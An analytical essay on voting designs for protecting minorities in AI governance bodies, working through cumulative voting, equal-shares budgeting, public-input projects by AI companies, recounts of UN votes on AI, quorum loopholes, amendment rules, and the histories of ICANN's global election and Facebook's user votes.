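Reserved seats guarantee a group representation regardless of how many votes it can win. Forethought reports that GAVI, a partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, reserves five board seats for developing countries and five for donors, with others for civil society, the vaccine industry and research institutes. A body governing AI could reserve seats for people with disabilities or for speakers of smaller languages. But someone must define the groups and decide who speaks for them, and a group that becomes important later has no seat.

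Proportional representation lets voters define the groups themselves. Suppose 100 members elect a ten-person panel, and 60 support one list of candidates and 40 another. If the larger side wins every seat, the panel is split 10 to 0. Under proportional representation, it is split 6 to 4. The four can ask questions, see documents and look for allies, but they still lose whenever the six vote together.

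Cumulative voting, which Guinier favoured, gets a similar result without lists. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give several to one candidate. Suppose 100 voters are filling five seats. A minority of 20 can give all its 100 votes to one candidate. The other 80 voters have 400 votes, or 80 for each of five candidates, so they can't stop the minority's candidate from winning a seat.

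| Size of minority | Votes for its one candidate | Most the others can give to each of five | Is a seat guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80 | 84 | No |
| 17 | 85 | 83 | Yes |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | Yes |

In general, a well-organised group is sure of a seat if its share of the voters is more than 1/(number of seats + 1). But if the 20 split their votes equally between two candidates, each gets 50 and both can lose.

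Chilton County, Alabama, adopted cumulative voting for its seven-member commission after a voting rights lawsuit. In 1988 it elected its first Black commissioner, Bobby Agee, although only about one resident in nine was Black. That is slightly below the one-in-eight share that guarantees a seat, but Agee came first because his supporters concentrated their votes on him while white voters spread theirs.

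Any organised group can use cumulative voting, whether or not it is vulnerable, including shareholders with a commercial interest in a weaker safety policy. Giving these groups some of the seats is still less dangerous than giving them a veto, which would let them block everyone else.

### Dividing a budget fairly

Proportional methods can also choose projects. Suppose 100 members have 100 units to spend on safety research. Sixty of them support three projects that cost 30 each, and the other 40 support two that cost 20 each. The standard method funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. The majority's three projects use 90 units, which leaves too little for either of the minority's.

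A newer method, equal shares, gives each member control of one unit of the budget. A project wins if its supporters can pay for it together. The 60 members in the majority each spend half a unit on one project and half on another, which uses up their money. The 40 in the minority do the same for their two projects. The majority gets two projects costing 60 units in total, and the minority gets two costing 40.

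*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reviews a 2023 trial of equal shares in the Swiss city of Aarau, which had 50,000 francs to spend and 33 proposals from residents. Each of the 1,703 voters distributed ten points among at least three projects, a form of cumulative voting. Equal shares funded 17 projects, while the standard method would have funded seven from the same ballots. It dropped two expensive projects, the third and sixth most popular, and added twelve cheaper ones. By Pournaras's measure, the share of voters whose preferences the result satisfied rose from 50% to 75%.

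The city also surveyed residents before and after the vote. Afterward, 26% more of them preferred the new methods and 44% more thought them fairer, including people whose own projects had lost. This is encouraging because a voting method protects a minority better if the majority accepts it. But 3,593 people answered the first survey and only 808 the second, and those who answered again may have liked the process more than those who didn't. About 12% of eligible residents voted. The comparison with the standard method is also hypothetical, since residents knew about equal shares when they proposed their projects and might otherwise have proposed different ones.

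Pournaras also reports simulations of 363 voting scenarios in which more than 50,000 AI-generated voters stood in for people who had abstained. The AI voters' mistakes changed results less under proportional methods than under the standard method. This would matter if AI systems began to vote for absent people, though a stable result may not be the one those people would have wanted.

An AI body could use equal shares to choose research projects, audits or languages for safety testing. The method would not help with a question that needs a single answer for everyone, such as whether to halt a training run. A large safety study could also lose, as expensive projects did in Aarau, even if it were worth more than a dozen small ones.

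### Asking the public about AI models

AI companies have also tried to protect minorities by looking for rules that people with different opinions can all accept. In Anthropic's 2023 project, Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans wrote 1,127 statements about how a model should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The Polis software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and Anthropic favoured statements with support in both groups over those that were merely popular overall.

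The test multiplies the shares of each group that agree. Suppose one group has 800 people and the other 200:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

The first statement would win a simple count, but the second scores higher on the test because strong support in the large group can't make up for a lack of support in the small one. The test works like a concurrent majority, except that nobody has to decide beforehand which groups count. In Anthropic's project, opposing statements about whether a model should prioritize the common good or individual liberty failed the test.

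The resulting principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A research model trained on them showed less social bias than a comparable model trained on the company's principles, and did about as well on language and math tests. The result is evidence that public input need not make a model worse. It doesn't show that the small group was better off, since Anthropic didn't measure how satisfied each group was with the finished model.

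The test protects people from rules they dislike, but it doesn't help a group whose needs the others haven't noticed. *Inclusive.AI*, a study of voting on AI by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, cites an app for blind people that used an AI model to describe photographs. Blind users protested when a sudden change stopped the app from describing pictures with people in them. Sighted participants might have skipped a statement on this subject or worried more about privacy. Among 1,000 people, the few blind participants would also be too scattered to form an opinion group of their own.

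One remedy is to consult such groups separately. Google DeepMind's STELA, one of the early projects that Ovadya and colleagues list, held discussions with groups that technology companies have often overlooked. Separate discussions can reveal needs that a general survey would miss, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give those needs.

OpenAI ran a larger international exercise in 2025, called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to questions on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It found that participants mostly agreed with the document, and it changed several passages where they didn't. But it declined some changes participants favoured, including one on political content tailored to particular audiences,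 because it thought the risks too great.

This was advice, and OpenAI kept the final decision. Average agreement is also a poor measure of how minorities fare, since a rule can match most people's rankings and still offend the same small group every time. The survey was in English, so it left out many speakers of the languages that models handle worst.

Sharma and colleagues tested how the voting method affects people whom AI developers often neglect. Their 183 participants included blind people in the United States and people in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. After discussing stereotypes in AI-generated images, the participants voted on how a developer should handle vague image requests, such as one for a nurse and a chief executive.

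The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. Half used ranked voting and half used quadratic voting, in which casting n votes for one option takes n² tokens. Within each half, some groups divided the voting tokens equally, while in others a fifth of the participants had four-fifths of the tokens. Each of those voters had 16 times as many tokens as anyone else, but under quadratic voting they could cast only four times as many votes for a single option.

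The published averages for 102 participants from the first round show how people divided their tokens:

| Condition | Leave the model as it is | Use more information about the user | Learn the user's preferences | Let users add tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Ranked, equal tokens | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
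| Ranked, unequal tokens | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |

According to the study's summary, different voting arrangements produced different winners, but in these averages, learning the user's preferences always came first and only second place changed. The averages count each person equally, so the totals may have differed where a few people held most of the tokens. In a simple analysis, the voting method had a statistically significant effect on how people divided their tokens, but the effect was not significant once the analysis included an interaction between voting method and token distribution.

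Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic arrangement overall. They also rated quadratic voting about 0.4 points fairer than ranked voting on a five-point scale, but gave it lower marks for civil liberties and participation. The researchers asked more than 20 such questions of groups of fewer than 50 people, so one or two of the differences could easily be due to chance.

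The experiment measured whether people felt the process was fair. To find out whether quadratic voting protects a minority, researchers would have to identify people with an unusual and important need before the vote, then check whether those people got what they needed more often under quadratic voting than under other methods.

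## Testing a voting rule on real figures and allowing for its amendment

It takes an experiment to find out how a voting method affects a minority, but many faults in a rule show up on paper. A designer needs the text of the rule, a list of the members and the results of some past votes. The test has four steps:

1. List the smallest groups of members that can pass a proposal, and the smallest that can block one.
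2. Take real votes from a similar body and recount them under the new rule.
3. Change the attendance and the membership, then repeat the first two steps.
4. For each vote, ask which of the losers would leave and what the body could still do without them.

### A divided vote on AI

In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian newspaper, gives 42 abstentions. The higher figure is probably right, because it brings the total to 183 of the 193 member states, close to the turnout of 183 and 184 in two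 of the committee's other votes. The committee decides by simple majority, so the difference doesn't affect the result.

The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development. It also covered support for the UN's scientific panel on AI and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that first met in July 2026. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, the draft's sponsors wanted wider access to AI for developing countries and opposed a monopoly by a few states or companies.

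The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union, represented by Ireland, complained that the text was out of line with a previous commitment and tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had started. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia denied that the draft duplicated existing processes.

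| Rule | What the draft needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (the actual rule) | More votes for than against | Passes, with 58% of 136 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 91 of 136 | Fails, 12 short |
| Majority of those taking part, including abstainers | 92 of 183 | Fails, 13 short |
| Absolute majority | 97 of 193 | Fails, 18 short |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails |

A different rule would also have changed whom the sponsors needed to persuade. If 18 abstainers had voted in favor, the sponsors would have had an absolute majority, but 97 votes to 57 is only 63%, short of two-thirds. If 18 opponents had abstained instead, the vote would have been 79 to 39, which meets the two-thirds threshold but is no closer to an absolute majority.

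Under a two-thirds rule, the sponsors would therefore have had good reason to negotiate over procedure with Ireland and Canada, which together spoke for 30 states. Under an absolute majority rule, they would have done better to seek the support of abstainers such as Zambia, which complained that poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next global dialogue.

The committee's approval is not final, since it only recommends drafts to the General Assembly, as a United Nations report on its 2025 session shows. Kommersant expected the full Assembly to consider this draft in December 2026.

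Opponents in the UN General Assembly could first try to change the required majority. The UN Charter allows the Assembly, by a simple majority, to add new categories of question to those that need two-thirds. In 1970 the Assembly voted 51 to 49 to give China's seat to the government in Beijing, but the proposal failed because members had already decided that it needed two-thirds. If all 79 supporters of the AI draft voted against such a change, the draft's 57 opponents would need 23 abstainers to vote with them.

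### Choosing votes to recount

A single vote is a narrow test of a voting rule, so a designer should apply the rule to several votes, including some that weren't close. The Associated Press reported that the members of the scientific panel were approved by 117 to 2. A United Nations summary of the 2025 disarmament debates records a vote of 118 to 9 for a text on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) records a vote of 174 to 2 for a text on digital technology and development.

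| Vote | For and against | Two-thirds of votes cast | Absolute majority (97) | Two-thirds of all members (129) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance, 2026 | 79 to 57 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Scientific panel, 2026 | 117 to 2 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 to 9 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Trade and development, 2026 | 134 to 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Digital technology, 2025 | 174 to 2 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

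Requiring two-thirds of votes cast gives the same result as requiring an absolute majority in all five votes, so these votes give no reason to prefer either rule. Requiring two-thirds of all members is much stricter. It would have defeated the scientific panel, which only two states opposed, because another 74 abstained or didn't take part.

A consensus requirement would have put all five at risk. In November 2026 the Second Committee approved 13 texts, only one of them without a vote.

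Recounting past votes under a different rule has a serious weakness, because people adapt to the rules they work under. Russia needed only more votes for than against, so it had little reason to satisfy the European Union. Under a two-thirds rule, it might have written a milder draft and won. Under consensus, some of the states that voted against the other texts might have objected but let them pass. A recount also leaves out proposals that nobody made because they were sure to fail. General Assembly resolutions on AI don't bind states, so a government can vote for one more casually than it would vote for a limit on its own companies.

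A more demanding test also allows for lower attendance. On the same occasion the committee rejected an amendment to the trade text by 110 votes to 50, with 5 abstentions. Only 165 states took part, 18 fewer than in the AI vote. If attendance at the AI vote had been equally low, and all 18 absent states had been supporters, the AI draft would still have passed by 61 to 57.

Changing the membership can matter far more. The UN's official lists name the states on each side, so a designer can repeat the count for a smaller group or with weighted votes. Under the rules of "Intelsat for AGI", the draft would fail, because the United States opposed it and would hold a majority of the votes.

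### The World AI Cooperation Organization's rule

A new organisation has no past votes to recount, but the first and third steps still work. According to Magliveras, the World AI Cooperation Organization's Council has a quorum of two-thirds of all member states. If the Council can't reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

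The table gives the numbers for the 29 states that first signed the agreement, the 38 later counted as founding members, and two other membership sizes. The numbers apply when every member present votes yes or no.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
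| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |
| 100 | 67 | 45 | 67 | 34 |

The rule sounds strict, but two-thirds of two-thirds is four-ninths, so a proposal can pass with the support of less than half the members.

Magliveras gives slightly lower figures: 13 votes in a Council of 29 members and one vote in a Council of three. Two-thirds of the 20 members present is 13.3, and two-thirds of two is 1.3, so the correct figures are 14 and 2. His numbers are possible only if someone abstains and the Council, like the General Assembly, doesn't count abstentions as votes. Thirteen votes to 6 with one abstention is 68%, which is enough. Under that rule, one state could decide alone in a Council of three if the only other state present abstained, or in a Council of 29 if the other 19 present all abstained.

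The quorum can also give opponents of a proposal a reason to stay away. Suppose 14 supporters and 5 opponents attend. Only 19 of the 29 members are present, so the Council can't decide anything. If a sixth opponent comes to vote against it, she completes the quorum and the proposal passes by 14 to 6.

A minimum number of votes in favour would solve both problems. If a proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast and also at least 15 votes from the 29 members, a few states could not pass it while the rest abstained, and an opponent's attendance would never help it pass. The Council could then drop the attendance requirement. However, uncontroversial proposals could fail because too few members cared enough to attend.

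The words "every effort" are another weak point. If a majority can declare that efforts to reach consensus have ended, it may do so as soon as it loses patience, but if every member has to agree, each has a veto. A time limit, such as the 60 days after which the original Intelsat relaxed its rule on some decisions, would settle when efforts end.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so it could start with only three members. Any two of them could then adopt rules of procedure, set the scale of contributions and decide on applications from new members. If all 38 founding members later joined and attended, it would take 26 votes to change what two had adopted, unless the Council could agree by consensus.

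Requiring more ratifications would prevent this but could cause a long delay. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea needed 60 and took almost 12 years to come into force. A better remedy is to let the organisation start small and have its first rules lapse once it has, say, 20 members, unless the larger Council adopts them again.

### Asking who would leave

A proposal can win by a comfortable majority and still damage the body that passes it. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. The United States, which provided 22% of the budget, stopped paying and left at the end of 2018. That same year, Japan lost a vote on commercial whaling in the International Whaling Commission by 41 to 27. It left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

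Japan's departure is the closer analogy for AI, because a state that leaves an AI body can resume whatever the body had forbidden. The analogy is imperfect because AI development, unlike whaling, needs imported chips. In the UN vote, the losing side included the United States, Japan and the European Union, which together have most of the leading developers outside China and the main makers of advanced chipmaking equipment. They had no reason to leave, since the resolution didn't bind them. If the same 79 states had voted to halt large training runs, the losers could have left, and the winners would have had few means of stopping them.

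A designer can repeat this exercise for each recounted vote. If the states likely to leave don't have advanced AI, the body can carry on without them, although it may have treated them badly. If they are the states that train the models, the rule lets the majority make decisions it can't enforce. The body can require a larger majority for those decisions or make membership more valuable, for instance by controlling access to chips.

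A notice period also helps a little, because it gives both sides time to negotiate. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization must give at least a year's notice of withdrawal and still have to settle their contributions. But a year is a long time in AI development, and a government that has already decided to leave may ignore a halt before the year is up.

### Simulated voters

Old votes can't show how members would adapt to a new rule, so some researchers have used AI models to simulate the members. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) built a society of 17 AI agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a journalist and a mediator. Each acting role had a detailed persona that included past traumas, hidden aims and subjects likely to provoke an outburst. The agents debated and legislated over ten sessions, with a 40% budget shortfall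 in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth.

The researchers varied three features of the society. Elections used plurality voting or proportional representation. The constitution was either minimal or a fuller charter that told politicians to put public welfare first, include minorities and state the trade-offs in their decisions. Debate was either free or led by the mediator, which looked for compromises. A program then searched the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for signs of power-seeking, such as proposals to bypass the legislature, and gave each society a score.

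| Average result | Minimal charter, free debate | Fuller charter, free debate | Fuller charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking score (lower is better) | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

These differences are large, and Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that the design of institutions can strongly restrain AI agents. But the charter worked by adding instructions to the agents' prompts, and the main score measured the agents' language. A model told to respect minorities will write fewer speeches about silencing them. The result is some evidence that AI agents follow such instructions under pressure, but much weaker evidence that a charter would restrain a human politician, who can read it and ignore it.

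All three societies in the table used plurality elections, so the figures don't show whether proportional representation would have done better. Srinivasan and Patapati also note that they ran each design only a few times and that their scoring method can miss subtle manipulation.

Even a much larger simulation would have trouble predicting real votes, because real delegates follow instructions from their governments, remember old favours and can lose their jobs. The simulated citizens and legislators were also all copies of one model, DeepSeek-R1, so they may have shared habits that no group of real people would share.

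Simulations are more useful for finding loopholes. A designer could give AI agents the World AI Cooperation Organization's rules and ask them to pass an unpopular proposal. If an agent discovered the trick with abstentions, a person could check it by hand in a minute, whether or not the agent behaved like a diplomat.

### How hard should the rules be to change?

No test will find every fault, so a body also needs a way to amend its rules. If amendment is too easy, it cancels the protections in the other rules. Suppose a body of 100 members requires a two-thirds vote to publish a model's weights but only a simple majority to change its voting rules. Fifty-one members can abolish the two-thirds requirement and then publish the weights the same day.

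In 2013, the US Senate needed 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a nomination, and the majority party didn't have them. The Senate voted 52 to 48 to reinterpret the rule so that a simple majority was enough for most nominations. The amendment rule should therefore be at least as strict as the strictest rule it protects, and someone other than the current majority has to be able to enforce it.

Strict amendment rules can also entrench one member's veto, as they have at the International Monetary Fund. Its founders required the approval of three-fifths of the members, with four-fifths of the weighted votes, to amend its agreement. An amendment in 1978 raised the four-fifths to 85%, when the American share was falling towards 20%. This preserved the American veto, which the United States can now also use to block changes to the 85% rule. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together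 have about 14% of the votes, just too little to block an amendment.

In 2010 the International Monetary Fund's members agreed on a reform that would give emerging economies a larger share of the votes. It took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress didn't approve it until the previous month. By then China and other emerging economies had founded their own development banks, probably partly out of frustration with the delay.

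Members who can't amend a rule may also go around it. The first constitution of the United States required all 13 states to agree to any amendment, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a federal import duty. Five years later a convention wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states ratified it. The members able to go around a rule are usually the strong ones, as when the major trading powers left GATT. A rule that is nearly impossible to amend may therefore protect weak members for less time than its text suggests.

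Thresholds also tend to be easier to raise than to lower. In a body that decides by simple majority, 51 of 100 members can adopt a two-thirds rule, but repealing it then takes 67. A party that expects to lose its majority has an obvious reason to raise the threshold first. A body can prevent this by requiring any new threshold to win at least the majority it would impose, so that a two-thirds rule needs 67 votes to adopt as well as to repeal.

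The greater danger may be a bad fixed rule or a temporary majority, depending on the subject. Technical figures go out of date quickly and should be easy to change. The rules on who votes and what majority they need should be harder to change, because a temporary majority could rewrite them to make itself permanent. Schwartzberg's method of two votes a year apart would suit these rules, because a temporary majority would often break up before the second vote. Both votes would have to require a majority large enough to protect the strictest rule.

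The two kinds of rule are sometimes hard to tell apart. Under Forethought's plan for "Intelsat for AGI", member countries may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the organisation approves. The organisation can adjust this limit as methods improve. The draft treaty doesn't list such an adjustment among its major decisions, so the United States could apparently make it with its own 52% of the votes. Raising the limit a hundredfold would lift the restriction on most projects, and lowering it far enough would bring other members' small models under American control. A safer version would let a simple majority move the limit within a fixed range, perhaps doubling or halving it once a year, and treat any larger change as an amendment.

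### Rules with an end date

Founders who can't agree on permanent rules can adopt temporary ones. The first Intelsat agreement, in 1964, was explicitly an interim arrangement, with definitive rules due by the start of 1970. The negotiations overran, and the new agreements took effect only in February 1973. The interim rules favoured the United States and stayed in force until then, so the country lost nothing by the delay.

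The definitive rules still reduced the United States' power considerably. They capped its share of the votes and let the board take important decisions with the votes of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the voting shares, or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. The United States could still block the first route by itself, but it needed three allies to block the second.

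"Intelsat for AGI" copies the idea of an interim treaty, under which members would make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This fits one of Forethought's aims, to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. But the draft has no provision for the deadline passing without agreement.

If the treaty lapsed, the organisation's members would have no agreed way to control its models. The United States would probably have the advantage, because half of the organisation's computing power would be on American soil, although the plan also gives every founding member access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the treaty continued, the United States would keep its majority and could let the talks drag on. To give the United States a reason to negotiate, the treaty could instead cut its share of the votes by five points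 each year after the deadline until the members agreed on new rules.

Members could also dispute when the five years begin. If necessary, an expert committee would judge whether a system met the draft's definition of AGI. Because that definition covers essentially all economically useful work, a member that liked the interim rules could argue for years that AI still couldn't do some jobs. The draft doesn't list the choice of experts as a major decision either, so the United States might be able to choose them alone. A fixed date would be much harder to dispute, though less closely tied to events.

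The timing of the final agreement may matter more to the other founders than the voting formula. In the 1960s the Europeans had good reason to postpone the final agreement on satellites, because they expected to have more knowledge and bargaining power later. In AI, the bargaining power of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea is greatest while the United States still needs their equipment and chips. Five years after AGI, the United States might be able to replace both, so these countries would do better to demand the definitive rules before they help to build AGI.

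## Securing the conditions for an election

A deadline for new rules or new leaders helps only if the body can hold a vote that its members will accept. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl listed seven institutions that separate a democracy from a country that merely holds votes: elected officials, free and fair elections, a vote for nearly all adults, the right to stand for office, freedom of expression, independent sources of information, and the freedom to form parties and other associations. A country needs most of them long before election day.

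Dahl was writing about countries, which already have courts, police and population registers. A body that governs AI usually has none of these, so its founders need a more basic checklist:

- A settled roll: the list of voters closes on a known date, before the campaign can change it.
- Verified identity: each voter is real and votes once.
- Free candidacy: people whom the current leaders dislike can get on the ballot.
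- Access to information: voters can learn about the choice from someone other than those in charge.
- A secret ballot, or an open one that the founders chose for a reason.
- An independent count.
- A route for disputes: someone outside the contest can order a recount or a new vote.
- Losers who accept the result.

The last condition is the hardest to arrange, because the organisation that calls the vote may be one of the losers.

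### When the voters are states

States are easier to list than people, and a country can't be registered twice, but two governments may claim the same seat. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, both the new regime and the elected government it had overthrown claimed to represent the country at the United Nations. The General Assembly put off the decision, which left the elected government's ambassador in place.

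A secret ballot protects voters from anyone who might pay or punish them for their vote, but a delegate votes on behalf of a public that may want to know how the delegate voted. The General Assembly therefore records each state's vote on most contested resolutions but holds elections by secret ballot, since a small state might be afraid to vote openly against a powerful neighbour's candidate. Secrecy also lets a government promise its vote to several candidates without being caught. An AI body that included both superpowers would have good reason to accept that drawback.

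States also need a body that can rule on disputed elections. The founding treaty of the UN's shipping organisation reserved at least eight seats on its safety committee for the largest shipowning nations. In 1959 the members passed over Liberia and Panama, which had the third and eighth largest fleets, because foreigners owned most of the ships registered there. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960, by nine votes to five, that leaving them out broke the treaty, and the members then elected a new committee. An AI body that reserved seats for the most advanced states could face the same dispute over a country that hosts many data centres owned by foreign companies.

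### ICANN's worldwide election

The most ambitious attempt to let individuals around the world elect the leaders of a technical body was the 2000 board election at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ICANN, a non-profit company in California, coordinates the names and addresses that let computers find each other online. When it took over this work from US government contractors in 1998, it promised internet users nine of the 19 seats on its board. The 2000 election filled five of them, one for each region of the world.

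Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could register online for free. ICANN then sent each person a number by post, which they had to enter on its website to activate their membership. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, wrote in its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* that ICANN expected about 20,000 people at most to register. *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), a study by researchers and campaigners from several countries who called themselves the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, gives the full count.

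| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Registered online | 158,593 | – |
| Activated their membership | 76,183 | 48% |
| Voted | 34,035 | 45% |

Some people lost interest, but others never had the chance to vote. The rush to register overwhelmed ICANN's servers in July 2000, and the Carter Center (2000) said the number of people unable to register was "quite possibly in the thousands". ICANN addressed all its letters in the Latin alphabet, and the US post office returned about 10,000 of them, many probably from China. Who could vote therefore depended partly on server capacity and the quality of each country's postal service.

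### A registration drive or a capture?

The rush began with national rivalry. In May, ICANN published registrations by country, and Japan was far behind the United States and Germany. Japanese companies and officials feared losing the country's only director, so they set up a forum to recruit voters. A banner on Yahoo! Japan warned that the national interest was at stake. Member companies emailed their employees asking them to register, and later told them how to vote and for whom. China's domain-name registry is thought to have responded with its own campaign, in which people who registered could win a computer.

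| Country | 22 May | 19 July | 26 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 338 | 20,261 | 33,227 | 38,931 |
| China | 41 | 71 | 28,732 | 33,670 |
| Germany | 4,107 | 8,674 | 17,409 | 20,475 |
| United States | 6,915 | 12,115 | 18,012 | 19,501 |
| United Kingdom | 669 | 1,633 | 2,080 | 2,150 |

The Japanese government and several large companies supported Masanobu Katoh, who won the Asia-Pacific seat with 13,913 of the 17,745 votes. Japanese civil society groups objected that the drive violated democratic principles. Members of the forum replied that they had checked the election rules and found nothing against it. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study adds that Japanese employers had until recently often told staff how to vote in ordinary elections.

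Any campaign tries to get more people to register, and nobody can tell from the roll whether the new voters were persuaded or pressured. The instructions from employers are the real problem, because people voting online may do so at work, where a manager could see their vote. ICANN used neither of two safeguards that can reduce this danger. One is to let people vote online as often as they like and count only the last vote, as Estonia does in its national elections. The other is to forbid employers to tell staff how to vote.

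The growing roll also kept a candidate off the ballot. Candidates whom ICANN's committee hadn't nominated needed endorsements from 2% of their region's active members, so every new registration in Japan raised the requirement for candidates from smaller places. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan got 765 endorsements. Two per cent of the region's 38,246 members is just under 765, but ICANN required 768. ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) lists requirements slightly above 2% in three other regions as well, perhaps because ICANN used a different count. ICANN could have avoided this doubt by closing the roll before announcing the number.

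Africa had the opposite problem. Only 130 people voted there, and 67 votes were enough to elect a director to a board that made decisions for the whole internet.

Despite all this, the Carter Center's observers found no sign of vote manipulation and judged the count accurate. They couldn't say whether the voter list was sound or whether votes had stayed secret. They were also poorly placed to judge, since the official monitoring committee never started work and they mostly watched a website. Still, the losing candidates accepted the results, and the winners took their seats without controversy. Two of the winners were outsiders: Karl Auerbach, a critic of ICANN's management, in North America, and Andy Müller-Maguhn, spokesperson for a German hackers' club, in Europe.

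### Why ICANN stopped holding elections

Two studies in 2001 recommended different rules for electing ICANN directors. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study recommended keeping the voter roll open to anyone who registered, and letting those members elect at least as many directors as the industry and technical groups did. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) concluded that a roll of email addresses was open to fraud and to capture by one country, and that checking everyone by post could ruin ICANN financially. It proposed letting only domain name owners who paid a fee vote, and having them elect six of the 19 directors.

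The board adopted neither plan. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002) records that the board passed its resolutions by 14 votes to 1, with two abstentions. In them, the board questioned whether worldwide online voting could be fair or affordable when the voters were "self-selected and largely unverifiable" and an organised group could easily capture the result. It called instead for local user organisations to take part in ICANN's work. Auerbach voted against the resolutions and Müller-Maguhn abstained. In his *Diary* (2002), Auerbach complained that directors had received most of the resolutions only a few hours before the meeting.

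The board's concern about unverifiable voters was fair, but it had designed the voter roll itself, and a weak roll is as much a reason to build a better one as to stop voting. The directors also had a reasonable argument about participation. Ivan Moura Campos, who had won the Latin American seat, said that voting without participation was at best a smoke screen.

The user-elected directors could not protect the elections. Three of the five backed an amendment promising that they would have successors, elected or chosen another way, but it failed by 12 votes to 5. The Study Committee had foreseen the danger and recommended requiring a supermajority for later changes to ICANN's structure. But the resolutions passed with 14 of 17 votes, or 82%, which is more than almost any supermajority rule requires. Protecting the elections required a concurrent majority rule, under which most of the user-elected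 directors also had to agree. The same three directors could then have refused to support the resolutions until the board accepted their amendment.

### Facebook's user votes

Facebook gave its users a vote in 2009, after many of them protested a change to its terms of use. The company would put a proposed change to a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on it, and the result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. Facebook held three such votes.

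| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind | Users' choice | Facebook's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | 60 million | 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% for the old terms | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | 300 million | 88% for the old terms | Adopted the new ones and ended the votes |

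In 2009, turnout in Facebook's user vote was far too low to bind the company, but ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that Facebook would adopt the users' choice anyway and consider lowering the turnout threshold, which it ultimately kept at 30%. In June 2012, nearly 298,000 people voted for the old terms, according to the company statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, but Facebook treated that result as advisory.

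The threshold therefore mattered only when users disagreed with the company, and Facebook got the terms it wanted all three times. Researchers had called the first vote "democracy theatre", according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. The number of votes needed also rose fivefold in under four years because Facebook gained users while the rule stayed the same.

Facebook did have reasons for ending the votes. Before the June result, its vice president Elliot Schrage argued in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012) that outside authorities now checked the company. It had agreed to regular privacy audits with the US Federal Trade Commission, and the Irish data protection authority had audited it too. In November, the company added that the trigger for a vote rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, according to a passage quoted by the campaign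 group Consumer Watchdog. Regulators can enforce the law in a way that users can't, but they can enforce only existing law, while a vote could stop a change that was legal but unpopular.

Users voted under the existing rule on the proposal to end voting. After 589,141 people voted to keep the old terms, Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, noted that less than 1% of users had taken part and announced that the changes would take effect that day.

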